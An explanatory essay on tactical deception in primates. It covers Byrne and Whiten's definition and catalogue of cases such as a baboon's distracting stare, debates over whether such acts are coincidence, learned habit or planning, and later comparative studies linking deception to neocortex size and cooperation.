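# Novelty and first occurrence as tests of tactical deception in primates

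## What is tactical deception, and why does it matter whether an act is new?

In the study of animal behaviour, tactical deception occurs when an animal misleads another with an act that it ordinarily uses honestly. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, psychologists at the University of St Andrews, introduced the term in 1985 to describe behaviour they had seen in chacma baboons. In 1988 they published a long article on the subject, which the journal printed with 26 short commentaries by other researchers and a reply.

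*Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) describes a young male baboon, not quite adult, called ME, who attacked a juvenile. The juvenile ran after him, screaming repeatedly, as young baboons often do when they have just managed to summon help. An adult male, HL, and several other adults then came running over the hill, grunting aggressively. ME saw them coming, stood up on his hind legs and stared into the distance across the valley. The adults stopped and looked the same way, and they did not threaten or attack him. The observers also looked, through 10 × 40 binoculars, but could find no predator or other baboon troop.

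This is record 73 in Whiten and Byrne's catalogue of apparent deceptions. The behaviour may have been a trick, but it could also have come about in other ways. Much of the argument over primate deception in the 1980s was about how to tell these possibilities apart.

### The 1985 definition

Byrne and Whiten framed their definition to include acts like ME's and exclude many others. It begins with "acts from the normal repertoire of an individual". Every baboon stands up and scans the horizon when it has spotted a predator or a neighbouring group, so ME needed no special movement to deceive. The definition also requires that the deceptive use be infrequent and occur in different contexts from the frequent, honest use. The honest counterpart of ME's act is the stare of a baboon that has seen a leopard. The deception depends on this honest use, because other baboons would not bother to look if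 most stares were at nothing. Whiten and Byrne gave a further reason to expect deception to be rare. An animal that deceives the same individual too often will no longer be believed, and it may also lose the help of others in the group, which matters a great deal to a primate.

The next clause is "another familiar individual is likely to misinterpret what the acts signify". "Familiar" restricts the term to animals that know one another. "Misinterpret" refers to what happens in the target, the animal whose behaviour the deceiver needs to change. HL took the stare to signify something out in the valley. The definition's only requirement for the agent, or deceiver, is that the act work "to the advantage of the actor", whatever the agent had in mind. ME's stare met this requirement because ME escaped a beating.

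Byrne and Whiten used "tactical" for the capacity to shift an ordinary act into a deceptive role when the situation favours it. Other deception is more fixed. A harmless insect with a wasp's colours has them all the time, whether or not there is anything to fool. Behaviour can be nearly as fixed as colour. In the deceptive behaviour that biologists report most often within a single species, some members of one sex habitually mimic the behaviour of the other. A ground-nesting bird that drags a wing as if injured when a fox comes near is responding to circumstances, but Irwin Bernstein, a psychologist among the commentators, pointed out that she need not intend to deceive the fox. Natural selection can produce the display without her understanding it.

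Whiten and Byrne revised their definition after accepting two objections from Robert Mitchell, of the Yerkes primate centre. Mitchell noticed that several of the cases had no honest counterpart. For example, a male chimpanzee who covers his erection with his hands when a rival appears is not misusing an ordinary signal. Mitchell also doubted that deception must be the rarer use of an act. Some birds give false alarm calls more often than true ones, and the false calls keep working because a listener who ignores a true alarm may die. The revised definition drops the requirements of low frequency, familiarity and contrast with an honest version. It requires only an act from the normal repertoire, used so that another individual is likely to misread it to the agent's advantage.

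Both versions define deception by its function and leave open what produces it. In a study of chimpanzees, Hare et al. (2006) explicitly distinguished tactical deception, meaning behaviour that functions to deceive, from intentional deception, in which one animal actively tries to manipulate what another experiences. They wrote that it was still unclear whether the primate cases were also intentional.

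### Coincidence, habit or plan

Suppose, then, that record 73 meets the definition. There are three broad explanations of why ME stood up and stared at that moment.

ME may have stared at the horizon by coincidence. Baboons scan the horizon often, so now and then one will do it just as trouble arrives. This explanation doesn't depend on anything in ME's past, and if it is right, he should be no more likely to stare the next time adults run at him than at any other time.

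He may have had a reinforced habit. An act is reinforced when its consequence makes the act more likely in future. The consequence can be something welcome, such as food or grooming, or the end of something unwelcome, such as a chase. The standard illustration comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in a puzzle box. A cat would thrash about until it happened to step on the treadle that opened the door, and over repeated trials it got to the treadle sooner. Thorndike generalised this trial-and-error learning in his "law of effect", which states that animals tend to repeat acts that have had good results. The cat need not understand how the latch works. Bernstein compared this to drivers, who can start an engine every day by turning a key whether or not they understand internal combustion.

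John Baldwin, a sociologist who had worked on learning in primates, showed how deception could develop as a habit. The process would begin when some ordinary act happened to mislead another animal and a reward followed. The act would then become more frequent, spread to similar situations (learning theorists call this generalisation), and take on subtler forms over many repetitions. Since this could start in infant play, an adult might have quite elaborate deceptive skills without ever having thought one up. ME, for example, might have been fleeing an older baboon some years earlier when a real disturbance across the valley made him stop and look. His pursuer looked too, and the chase ended. After a few such escapes, the sight of angry adults would be enough to make him stare. If the stare is a habit, then, it must have succeeded at least once before, and ME should stare again in similar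 circumstances, including some in which staring doesn't help him.

Or ME may have chosen to stare because he expected it to stop the adults. He could plan this without having succeeded with the trick before, but he would need to know something relevant, for instance that baboons look where other baboons are looking. If the stare worked, he would probably use it again, but he should also adapt it, and not use it when HL could see that the valley was empty.

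We would expect an animal to repeat an act whether it was a habit or a plan. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his commentary, an animal clever enough to invent a trick will notice that it worked and keep using it, so an observer who arrives late will see only a useful routine. The two explanations differ most sharply over the first use, because a habit needs a history of reward and a plan does not. This is why the newness of an act came to matter so much. Whiten and Byrne wrote in their reply that "it is the first use of a tactic that will tell us" whether the animal acquired it by conditioning, copied it or created it.

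The first occurrence of a deception is the first time an individual performs it. A deceptive act is novel, in the sense relevant to habit, if the individual uses it in a kind of situation where it has never brought a reward. ME's first deceptive stare at HL might not be novel in this sense if staring had already ended rough play with his age-mates. He also might not have invented it, since he could have watched another baboon do it.

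Luck is also hardest to rule out when an act is new. Earlier successes can't have reinforced a trick seen at its first use, but a single success may be chance. Seeing the same trick ten times makes chance very unlikely, but the animal could easily have learned it through reinforcement. In practice, observers seldom knew enough to face this dilemma. Whiten and Byrne sent fellow primatologists a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how each act had originated, and even the most diligent respondents could say almost nothing about it.

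### Morgan's canon

When the evidence fits both habit and planning, many psychologists apply a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, an observer should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Baldwin cited the canon against Whiten and Byrne, complaining that they had turned immediately to cognitive explanations and dismissed learning theory as "mindless behaviorism". Whiten and Byrne replied that they had assumed simple learning by default throughout and had claimed more in only a very few cases, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than their tone suggests.

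The canon puts the burden of proof on those who claim planning, but it does not show that ME's stare was a habit. Even if planning were common in a species, under the canon we would treat its members as habit-learners until someone collected observations that showed otherwise.

Cecilia Heyes, a Cambridge psychologist, thought the rule was harmful in this setting because it confuses how an animal came by a behaviour with whether the behaviour now has the flexibility people ordinarily take as a mark of thought. If researchers refuse to call an act intentional whenever it has a training history, they can never discover that conditioning sometimes produces intentional behaviour. Whiten and Byrne took her to mean that an animal might learn a tactic by trial and error and later use it with full insight into why it works, and they agreed. This seems right, and it limits the use of newness as a test.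 A genuinely new act is evidence against habit, but a history of reward is much weaker evidence against planning, since most human plans also rely on things that have worked before.

### Was ME deceiving anybody?

The philosopher Arthur Danto suggested a possibility that none of the three explanations covers, which is that ME may have believed something was there. A scent or a rustle too faint for human observers could have alarmed him, and a false sign would have alarmed him as much as a true one. In that case he misled the adults without deceiving them. The binoculars do not help, because we would expect the valley to be empty whether he was pretending or mistaken. Danto also thought that pretending would require quite elaborate reasoning. ME would have to work out that the adults would take his stare as genuine, care more about an invasion than about a junior's misbehaviour, and then forget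 why they had come.

Thomas, in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, raised a similar doubt about the example that opens Whiten and Byrne's article, in which a baboon, ME, takes up the alert posture while another chases it. ME might have mistaken a rock formation for a predator. Whiten and Byrne replied that this argument would count against all observational science, and that experimenters can never be certain they have controlled every variable either. That is a reasonable defence of fieldwork in general, but it gives no particular reason to think that ME saw nothing.

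If Danto is right, record 73 fails the 1985 definition, because ME was using the stare in its ordinary context and was mistaken about the facts. Under the revised wording, the verdict depends on how much one reads into the word "deployed". Newness doesn't help with this objection, because an honest mistake needs no history of reward and so can be as new as a planned deception. It would help more to know how often ME stared into empty valleys when nobody was after him. If he did so about as often as when he was in trouble, error or chance would be the more likely explanation, but if the false alarms came mostly when he was in trouble, they would be hard to explain as mistakes. It would also help to know what he did next, since a baboon that believed there was a leopard would presumably have stayed alert after the adults lost interest, but the published record stops before that.

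### Bennett's two questions

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's commentary, *Thoughts about Thoughts* (1988), did the most to separate the issues. Bennett imagines two animals, Agent and Patience. Agent does something, Patience responds in a way that suits him, and luck has already been ruled out. The first question is whether Agent acted intentionally, guided by some thought of what would follow. If he did, the next question is whether he aimed only at what Patience would do, or counted on changing her behaviour by changing her state of mind.

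Whether an act is new matters mainly as evidence of whether it was intended. The alternative is what Bennett calls a drill, in which Agent has found that a certain kind of movement brings a certain result in circumstances of a certain physical kind, and now makes the movement mechanically whenever he wants the result. An act with no such precedent cannot be a drill. But Bennett warned against relying on radical newness to show intention, and called the earlier psychologists who had done so muddled. If nothing in Agent's experience connected the act with its result, choosing it would be luck or a miracle, not a sign of insight. Bennett would be impressed by an animal that repeatedly reaches the same kind of result through many different movements, in response to many different cues. So when ME stares to stop an attack for the first time, the act may be a new use of the stare, but it must draw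 on knowledge ME already had.

The newness of an act is almost no evidence about whether Agent thought about Patience's mind. Bennett's treatment of distraction by looking away, the class that includes record 73, shows why. To plan this, ME would need to know only that baboons look where others look, and that they do not press an attack while looking elsewhere. Both are facts about posture and gaze. A baboon could combine them for the first time, in a situation it had never met, and have a real plan without any belief about what HL believed.

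Whiten and Byrne argued for going further because tracking another animal's attention may be simpler than tracking each of the endlessly varying positions of eyes, head and body that reveal it. They quoted the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who had concluded from their work with a chimpanzee that the ape must be a mentalist because it was not clever enough to be a behaviourist. Mitchell thought the evidence from children pointed the other way, since they learn to predict what people will do before they learn to reason about what people think. He suspected that in many of the cases, too, the agent intended a response from its victim but had no ideas about the victim's beliefs.

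## How were scattered sightings turned into a body of evidence?

Before 1985, primatologists who saw something like ME's stare usually told colleagues about it but didn't publish it. Whiten and Byrne thought this was because monkeys in a close-knit group seldom fool one another, and the trick is easy to miss when they do. Each observer therefore ended a study with a few stories and felt awkward about submitting them to a journal.

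Chimpanzees were the exception, because several well-known researchers, including Jane Goodall, Emil Menzel and Frans de Waal, had published accounts of them deceiving. No monkey had the same reputation for deception. Chimpanzees may simply deceive more, but Whiten and Byrne noticed that the people who wrote about them also tended to have little sympathy for strict behaviourism, so they may have been readier to see cleverness and write it down. Researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right from the published cases while most stories about other species were still passed on by word of mouth.

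### Collecting the records

Whiten and Byrne published their own baboon records in 1985, along with the definition. They then sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, chosen mainly from the membership lists of the International Primatological Society, asking for any behaviour that matched the definition and the baboon examples. They didn't try for a representative sample of primates because the opportunities to observe different species were too uneven. They hoped that a few records from each study would begin to form a pattern when pooled.

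Whiten and Byrne accepted all 75 records that people submitted, including some they doubted, so that people could argue about the doubtful cases before anyone built a stricter collection. In some cases the act may have had no deceptive purpose. In one of Whiten and Byrne's own baboon records, number 77, an animal led others away from a spot and later came back, but the others may have just happened to follow it, and it may then have taken the opportunity to return. In other cases it is unclear whether any animal was fooled. Altmann, who studied yellow baboons, reported that females groom mothers every day when they really want to touch the infant, and then asked whether an experienced mother is deceived at all.

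Whiten and Byrne excluded, for the time being, deception between species in captivity, such as a zoo ape fooling its keeper. They said only that these cases raise special problems of interpretation. One likely problem is that a captive animal has had a great deal of practice on its keepers, who reward and thwart it all day. They kept cases of deception among captive animals of the same species, as well as the few cases they found in print.

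Some respondents reported that they had never seen tactical deception. Whiten and Byrne kept these null replies and marked them in their results; otherwise the survey would have recorded only sightings. At least one has its own catalogue entry. In number 47, Dugmore, who had watched lemurs, replied that he thought ring-tailed lemurs lacked the intelligence for tactical deception.

A record in this collection is one written report, which can cover any number of events. Record 73 describes a single incident, record 13, by Robin Dunbar, covers five or six, and in record 19 Yukimaru Sugiyama reports seeing the same kind of behaviour more than 50 times in 27 years. So in 1988 Whiten and Byrne were wary of comparing numbers, and mostly compared species by which kinds of deception observers had reported at all.

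### Five classes, thirteen subclasses

To make that comparison, Whiten and Byrne sorted the records by function, meaning what the act achieves for the agent, and grouped thirteen subclasses into five classes. An observer can usually see what an act achieved, but most records lacked the evidence needed to sort them by what the agent understood. Whiten and Byrne thought a complete classification by understanding would be rash with the data they had.

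Some classes require a third animal. A tool is an animal that the agent uses to change the target's behaviour. A fall guy is a bystander towards whom the agent diverts a troublesome target. The table below lists the subclasses and the groups for which Whiten and Byrne had at least one candidate record. Cercopithecines are a large group that includes baboons, geladas, macaques and guenons. The cebids here are South American monkeys such as howlers and sakis.

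| Class | What the agent does | Groups with a candidate record |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Hides something from view | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees |
| | Keeps quiet | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees, cebids |
| | Avoids looking at something it wants | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees, gorillas |
| Distraction | Looks away at something else | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees |
| | Looks away and calls | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees |
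| | Leads the target away | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees |
| | Draws attention to its own body, for example by grooming | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees, cebids |
| Creating an image | Appears harmless or uninterested | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees, gorillas |
| | Appears friendly | Cercopithecines, chimpanzees |
| Using a tool | Misleads the tool about the agent's dealings with the target | Cercopithecines |
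| | Misleads one tool about another tool's dealings with the target | Cercopithecines |
| | Misleads the target about the agent's dealings with the tool | Cercopithecines |
| Deflection | Diverts the target to a fall guy | Cercopithecines |

Dunbar's record 13 is a case of concealment. Geladas normally give loud calls after mating, but he reported that pairs who mated covertly were completely silent.

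Besides ME's stare, another example of distraction comes from Shirley Strum, who recorded a female olive baboon taking meat from a male. He had killed an antelope and was reluctant to share it. She groomed him until he relaxed and lay back, then seized the carcass and ran off.

Dian Fossey supplied an example of creating an image. A low-ranking gorilla, Q, had been gazing at an infant whose mother outranked Q. Q then looked away, bent branches into a nest, sat in it for a moment, and moved a few feet closer to build another. After about 40 minutes and six nests, Q was sitting beside the mother and looking straight at the infant.

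In another of Dunbar's gelada records, a yearling used an adult male as a tool. Its mother would not let it nurse. It went to the male, hit his back and pulled his cape of fur until he turned and struck out at it. It ran to its mother, who had looked up at the commotion, and she let it nurse at once.

Sugiyama's record of Japanese macaques is an example of deflection. A young male was eating when he noticed a high-ranking older male three metres away. He looked aside, attacked a female feeding nearby and chased her. The older male joined the chase for a few metres, and the young male went back to eating.

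### Why did chimpanzees come out so far ahead of gorillas?

Chimpanzees had candidate records in nine of the thirteen subclasses and gorillas in two. In his commentary, Bernstein mistook these figures for the numbers of reports, which were 33 for chimpanzees and 2 for gorillas, an even wider gap. Whiten and Byrne had approached a similar number of observers for each species (12 for chimpanzees and 10 for gorillas), so the difference doesn't come simply from asking more chimpanzee observers.

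Whiten and Byrne offered three possible explanations for the difference between chimpanzees and gorillas. Chimpanzees may have greater social intelligence. Gorillas may have the ability but little use for it, because they live in small, stable families where deception is hard to get away with and gains little, while chimpanzees move in and out of a fluid community. Or people may have watched the chimpanzees more closely, since all the chimpanzee examples came from animals that were captive or fed by researchers, and such animals can be observed almost continuously. Whiten and Byrne doubted that anyone could correct for this by counting hours of observation, because an observer who is recording diet may not notice a deception.

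They did not choose between these explanations. I think the third is the hardest to dismiss, and the sources of the records support it. Nearly all the chimpanzee cases the article cites came from books and papers by a few authors, above all de Waal. The main exceptions are records that the Gombe researcher Frans Plooij sent in. So the 33 reports reflect the work of a few very attentive people, while the monkey records came from many more observers.

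Surprisingly, no chimpanzee record described an agent using another animal as a tool or a fall guy. These seem to be the most demanding kinds of deception, because the agent has to manage two other animals at once. Whiten and Byrne wondered whether chimpanzees are too clever to fall for such tricks. Strum doubted this, since humans fall for them, and took the difference as real. She thought baboons are the better deceivers, and that feeding wild chimpanzees makes their social life more like a baboon's. De Waal, who knew chimpanzees best, readily called them the more intelligent. Whiten and Byrne suggested that the species an observer knows best may look the most intelligent because the observer has learned to read it.

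The groups with no reported deception are even harder to interpret. Observers of lemurs and their relatives, marmosets and tamarins, leaf monkeys and gibbons reported none, but Whiten and Byrne had contacted only five to seven people for each, and the conclusion about lemurs and their relatives rested on three null replies. For orangutans, which two people had studied, they had neither a record nor a null reply. By contrast, they sent 59 questionnaires to people working on cercopithecines, the only group with records in every subclass. The commentator Smith pointed out that groups with more informants tended to have more kinds of deception recorded. We would expect this if deception were equally common in every group and people had looked harder in some, but the gap between chimpanzees and gorillas shows that this can't be the full explanation.

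### What the respondents could not say

The questionnaire asked observers whether they could rule out any of several possible origins for each act, such as insight, innovation, trial and error or imitation. Whiten and Byrne wrote that even their most assiduous respondents "could contribute next to nothing" on this question. People who had been studying something else wrote most of the records after the fact, and few of them had followed the animal since infancy.

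One of the exceptions comes from Goodall. A young chimpanzee called Figan, who had got only a couple of bananas because he was in a large group, suddenly stood up and walked off. The others followed him. Ten minutes later he came back alone and took his share. The observers thought this was a coincidence and allowed that it may have been one the first time, but then it happened "over and over again". This is close to a record of how a tactic started, and it suggests luck followed by repetition, though the repetition fits a habit and a plan equally well.

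Whiten and Byrne thought the gap was practical. They argued that an observer with a complete behavioural history of an individual should be able to recognise an imitation or an innovation without running an experiment.

### Rules for the next survey

Their guidelines for better records begin by accepting that no single observation can establish that a species is capable of a behavior such as intentional deception. The evidence often depends on where two or three animals were looking from moment to moment, which one observer can easily get wrong, and a single case may be a coincidence. They wanted repeated records of the same tactic, preferably from independent observers.

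They also wanted observers to record the base rate, or how often the act occurs anyway. Q may always have built six nests, and the baboon who stole the antelope may have groomed that male most of the time. Whiten and Byrne proposed calculating the probability that she would be grooming his chin in any given minute. If it were 1 in 1,000, they said, that would be the chance of error in rejecting the idea that the timing was a coincidence.

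This is a good start, but the figure applies to a minute picked in advance, and observers pick theirs afterwards because something striking happened. Suppose that males holding meat sat near this female for 500 minutes over a long study. If the minutes are independent, the chance that at least one contains a coincidental grooming is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Pooling the observations of a hundred primatologists adds many more minutes in which a coincidence could occur. Calculating this chance requires the total number of minutes in which the trick could have happened, including those in which nothing did, and contributors to a survey of deceptions rarely supply that.

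Under the guidelines, observers should also compare the target's responses. For example, if a chimpanzee hides his erection with his hand when a rival appears, they would check whether the rival reacts less often than when the chimpanzee leaves it uncovered. This would show whether the rival was deceived, whatever the chimpanzee intended. Whiten and Byrne also asked observers to decide beforehand which details to record, including things that fail to happen, because people tend to remember a good story as neater than it was.

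After reading the commentaries, Whiten and Byrne drew up ten questions for a new survey. Several concerned the quality of the sighting, such as how the observer knew that anyone was deceived, how the act differed from its ordinary version and how many hours the observer had spent with the species. Others concerned whether the target seemed to realise what had happened or took countermeasures, and whether the agent showed any sign of reading the target's mind. The question about origins was more specific than before. If an animal had used a tactic many times, contributors were to describe the first use in full and summarise the rest. They were to say whether and how the animal could have learned the tactic by trial and error or through reward for an original coincidence. They were also to mention any chance it had had to watch others, any earlier version of the tactic, and anything they could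 rule out. Whiten and Byrne expected the best data to come from future fieldwork by readers who had these questions in mind.

### From a catalogue to a measurement

Whiten and Byrne published an updated collection in 1990, *Tactical deception in primates: the 1990 database*, which filled 101 pages of the journal *Primate Report*. McNally and Jackson (2013) reused this catalogue in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. They reported that it used the revised definition and aimed to include every known record that fitted. They kept every record that its original observer considered tactical deception, because they thought the people who had made the observation were best placed to judge it.

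With a larger collection, Whiten and Byrne were willing to compare rates, which they had avoided in 1988. Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, adjusted the numbers for how much people had studied each group. After the adjustment, baboons and especially chimpanzees had disproportionately many records, while lemurs and their close relatives still had none. This partly addresses the earlier worry that a species might look deceptive merely because many people had watched it.

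The 1992 comparison also separated records by how much understanding they seemed to imply. Wherever tactical deception occurred among monkeys and apes, there were cases in which the agent seemed to work out what another animal could see, but those in which it seemed to attribute intentions to others were associated with the great apes, especially chimpanzees. From this, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* infers that the important changes in primate social evolution had more to do with life on the savannah and a larger neocortex, which goes with a larger body, than with any particular kind of social group.

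The neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, is enlarged in primates and supports much of their learning and flexible behaviour. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, Byrne and Corp (2004) tested the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, according to which primates evolved large brains to cope with the difficulties of living with one another. The hypothesis is hard to test without a measure of social skill, so they used the rate of recorded deception. According to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*, the sample covered 18 species from all the major branches of the primates and included only free-ranging animals, which excludes the captive chimpanzees that had complicated the 1988 table. After Byrne and Corp controlled for observer effort, species with a larger neocortex had higher rates of deception. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group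 size had a significant effect.

McNally and Jackson's later analysis makes this result look less secure. They argued that animals who cooperate only with cooperators give cheats a reason to hide their cheating, so species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more. They added newer published cases to the 1990 catalogue and scored cooperation in 24 species from 0 to 3, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They measured research effort by the number of scientific papers on each species between 1982 and 2012, and allowed for similarities between related species. Among free-ranging animals, the cooperation score predicted deception (coefficient 0.96, standard error 0.34, p = 0.010), while neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, did not (0.83, standard error 0.63, p = 0.20). When they added captive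 animals, the neocortex estimate fell to about zero.

I don't think this overturns the 2004 finding. With only 24 species, the free-ranging estimate for the neocortex is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect or a large one, and the cooperation scores are crude. McNally and Jackson called their analysis initial support for their hypothesis and warned that both the catalogue and their additions consist almost entirely of anecdotes. But their analysis does mean that which trait predicts deception depends on what else is in the model, so the link with brain size is fairly tentative.

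Both analyses are also vulnerable to differences in how generously observers interpreted what they saw. Correcting for study effort doesn't remove this problem, because it only adjusts for how much people watched. An observer who believes, as Dugmore did, that lemurs are not bright enough to deceive will probably describe an ambiguous act by a lemur as an accident, and might describe the same act by a chimpanzee as a trick. If observers expect more of species that behave in complicated ways, and those species tend to have a larger neocortex, some of the correlation could come from the observers' expectations. Measuring how much would require people to judge the same acts without knowing the species.

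### What the counts imply for a single act

Species comparisons can tolerate many mistaken records. If a quarter of the cases in the catalogue were coincidences, spread evenly over the species, the ranking would hardly change. The 2004 result could therefore be correct even if ME really did think there was a leopard across the valley. For the same reason, the result is very weak evidence about ME. The large number of baboon records makes it somewhat more plausible that a given baboon was deceiving, but it doesn't identify which records are mistaken. Bates and Byrne accept this in *Creative or created*, a later defence of using anecdotes. They hold that a single record can always be interpreted in more than one way, and that analysis becomes feasible only when many records show a behaviour recurring in similar circumstances.

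The counts are even weaker evidence of whether a deception was a habit or a plan, because the definition includes both. Byrne and Corp explained their result by proposing that deception depends on rapid learning and extensive social knowledge, and that the neocortex limits how well a species can learn in social settings. In *Monkeying around* (2004), the University of St Andrews' press release for the study, Byrne described the animal as learning quickly while taking account of many individuals, their kinship and their past dealings with one another. A baboon could do all of that through reinforcement. In *Clues to the origin of the human mind from primate observational field data* (2007), Byrne treated the records as an index of a species' capacity for subtle social manipulation, which he found to be widespread, but described intentional deception as rare and concentrated in the great apes.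 That second claim depends on judging the likely origin of each record, which the total number of records can't show.

A trick seen at its first use may be luck, and a repeated one may be habit. Pooling sightings could in principle ease this dilemma. If ten baboons in ten troops each succeeded with the same trick on their first attempt, luck would be a poor explanation, and none of them would have been rewarded for it before. Whiten and Byrne came close to this argument in their reply, when they defended pooling data from different observers and animals. But the argument works only if contributors know that each use was the first and also report the first attempts that failed. Respondents to the 1988 survey knew almost nothing about how the tricks originated, and Whiten and Byrne acknowledged that their method tended to select positive cases.

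## What signs were taken to show that an act was worked out?

Contributors could rarely say how a trick had begun, so Whiten and Byrne and their commentators had to look for evidence of planning in the act itself. They discussed several signs, most of which make either coincidence or habit less likely, but not both.

### Rarity and change of context

The 1985 definition contains two possible signs that an act was worked out, because it requires a deceptive act to be rare and to occur outside its ordinary context. Rarity is not evidence against coincidence, since a baboon will also rarely happen to stare across an empty valley just as trouble arrives. It is not evidence against habit either, since a baboon may seldom get the chance to use a well-practised trick, or the trick may stop working on animals that have just fallen for it.

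Danto thought the rarity of deception in primates was a reason to doubt that it happened at all. Dogs feint constantly in play fights, and he expected that if primates gained from deceiving one another, they would do it so often that nobody would need to ask for anecdotes. Whiten and Byrne answered that infanticide is also rare among primates and still matters. They expected deception to be common where the target has no way of checking, as when an infant calls for food and only the infant knows how hungry it is. So how often animals deceive seems to depend mainly on what their targets can check and what those targets stand to lose, which has little to do with whether the deceiver planned anything.

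Observers suspect a trick when an animal performs an act outside its usual context. To be sure the context has changed, they have to know the usual ones. Mitchell pointed out that this takes a catalogue of every situation in which the animal performs the act honestly, and Nicholas Thompson, a psychologist at Clark University, wanted a systematic review of the species' normal behaviour before anyone called an act anomalous. Even then, an animal can perform an act in an odd context by chance, and a learned response can spread to new contexts by generalisation.

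### Timing

Good timing is better evidence against coincidence, provided that the observer knows how often the act occurs anyway. But an act can come at a convenient moment for reasons other than luck or planning. One female olive baboon groomed a male until he lay back, then ran off with his antelope. She may have wanted the meat, seen that she couldn't get it, and groomed him because that was what she wanted next most. When the grooming happened to relax him, she could then have gone back to her original aim. Whiten and Byrne called this explanation "blind opportunism" and thought it would often be hard to refute.

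If a female baboon grooms a male to distract him from his meat, she should groom him in the way most likely to make him lie back, for example under the chin, and wait until he is slow to react instead of grabbing the meat as soon as he looks away. These details also make coincidence less likely, since a baboon grooms a particular male under the chin less often than she grooms him at all.

Whiten and Byrne thought only one record met both the statistical standard and this standard of fit. De Waal saw a male chimpanzee chase a female, who ran behind a tree. The male threw a brick at her on one side and moved to catch her on the side to which her attention would predictably shift. Whiten and Byrne said that this demonstrated limited planning. It seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but a chimpanzee that had often chased others round trees could have learned which way they dodge.

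### Tailoring

Tailoring means adjusting an act to what the target can see, hear or expect at that moment. Whiten and Byrne relied on it more than on any other sign, and one of their best examples came from Hans Kummer, who studied hamadryas baboons. These baboons live in units led by an adult male, who often doesn't tolerate a female grooming the younger male that follows the unit.

In record 26, Kummer watched a resting unit from a cliff slightly above it. An adult female shifted about 2 metres in 20 minutes without getting up. This brought her behind a rock roughly half a metre tall, and there she started grooming the young follower. Kummer judged that the leader could see her tail, her back and the crown of her head, but not her face, arms or front. The follower, sitting bent over, was also out of the leader's sight. The leader could therefore tell that she was there, but probably not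 that she was grooming. Kummer wrote that only the exceptionally slow, inch-by-inch movement made him doubt that the arrangement was accidental.

Whiten and Byrne asked what rule could have produced the female's posture. An agent-centred rule, such as "move until I can't see him", refers only to the agent's own position or view, while a target-centred rule refers to what the target can see. They argued that the posture was too finely adjusted to the leader's view to come from an agent-centred rule.

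This argument is weaker than it looks. If the leader couldn't see the female's face, she could hardly have seen his, and she would have ended up in much the same place by simply moving until he was out of sight. The record would be stronger evidence if she had kept her hands behind the rock while still able to watch him.

Bennett accepted that complicated manoeuvres of this kind are evidence of intention, but not of thoughts about the leader's mind. An animal could have a purely physical notion of a line of sight, based on distance and obstacles, and use it much as a hunting animal uses the wind to keep its scent from its prey.

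Baldwin's account of learning is a stronger objection, because it explains the feature that impressed Kummer. Baldwin noted that punishment commonly leads to hiding, keeping quiet and moving slowly. If the leader had attacked this female for grooming followers in the open, or for moving off abruptly, she could have learned to move slowly and to groom out of sight. So record 26 is fairly good evidence against coincidence but much weaker evidence against habit.

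Two of de Waal's chimpanzee records show more clearly what tailoring adds. Male chimpanzees begin courting by sitting with their legs apart, which displays the erection. In record 66, a male called Dandy was courting a female and looking around restlessly when Luit, an older male, unexpectedly came round the corner. Dandy immediately dropped his hands over his penis. Whiten and Byrne noted that an agent-centred rule such as "put hand in front of penis" would be enough to produce this response. A male who had been attacked a few times with his erection in view could have learned that rule.

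In record 67, Luit was courting a female while Nikkie, the top-ranking male, lay in the grass about 50 metres away. When Nikkie got up, Luit moved a few paces from the female and sat with his back to Nikkie. Nikkie came slowly towards him, his hair slightly on end, and picked up a heavy stone on the way. Luit kept looking round at Nikkie and then down at his own penis, which was gradually losing its erection. He turned and walked towards Nikkie only when it was no longer visible.

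Whiten and Byrne thought that Luit's looking back and forth between Nikkie and his own penis showed he was following something like "avoid Nikkie seeing my erect penis", because he was checking the two things this rule depends on. If he had only turned his back, he might have been trying not to see Nikkie. Coincidence is a very poor explanation for what he did. It also could not have been a fixed response to the sight of a rival, since Luit stopped when his erection had gone. He might still have learned to do this over several bad encounters.

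### How much tailoring would count against habit?

Whiten and Byrne proposed that a monkey represents another's attention if and only if it adjusts to one common factor, the other's focus of attention, across extensive variations in the positions of eyes, head and body. A single event contains too little variation to meet this standard, so most of the records fell short. Whiten and Byrne listed the missing comparisons. They wanted to know whether a baboon that distracts a pursuer by looking away stops when the pursuer turns his back, and whether it picks a plausible place to look, such as a distant and complicated scene rather than a nearby cliff face.

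Fossey described a gorilla, S, who was walking with her group when she looked up into a tree that held a nearly hidden clump of edible vine. S sat down and groomed herself until the four animals behind her had passed out of sight, then climbed up and took the vine. Her timing depended on the others being there, but Whiten and Byrne noted that this doesn't show she was taking account of what they could see. To show that, an observer would need to see her look at the vine while her companions were present but facing the other way.

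De Waal's record of Yeroen, an older chimpanzee who hurt his hand in a fight with Nikkie, comes closer to showing that an act was worked out. For nearly a week, Yeroen hobbled pitifully when Nikkie could see him and walked normally once he had passed behind Nikkie. This happened on many occasions, which rules out coincidence. The record is weaker evidence against habit, because if limping spared Yeroen an attack on the first day, it would have been reinforced by the second.

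The argument against habit depends on how many things an animal adjusts to. Whiten and Byrne applied this to Q, the gorilla who built six nests on her way to an infant she wanted to reach. A sceptic could say she followed a simple rule, such as "if the mother picks up the infant, make a nest". To act on the mother's opinion of her, Q would have to combine the mother's signs of nervousness, her own credibility after earlier uses of the trick, any recent threats to the infant, and the approach of other animals with the same aim.

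If each of those four were simply present or absent, there would be 16 combinations. An animal that behaved appropriately in nearly all of them would need either separate lessons for many of the cases or something that works like a judgement of the mother's state. Generalisation would reduce the number of lessons needed, so there is no sharp line between the two explanations. But the more varied the circumstances in which an animal behaves appropriately, the less a history of reward can explain. Nobody observed Q in enough circumstances to say which explanation fitted her.

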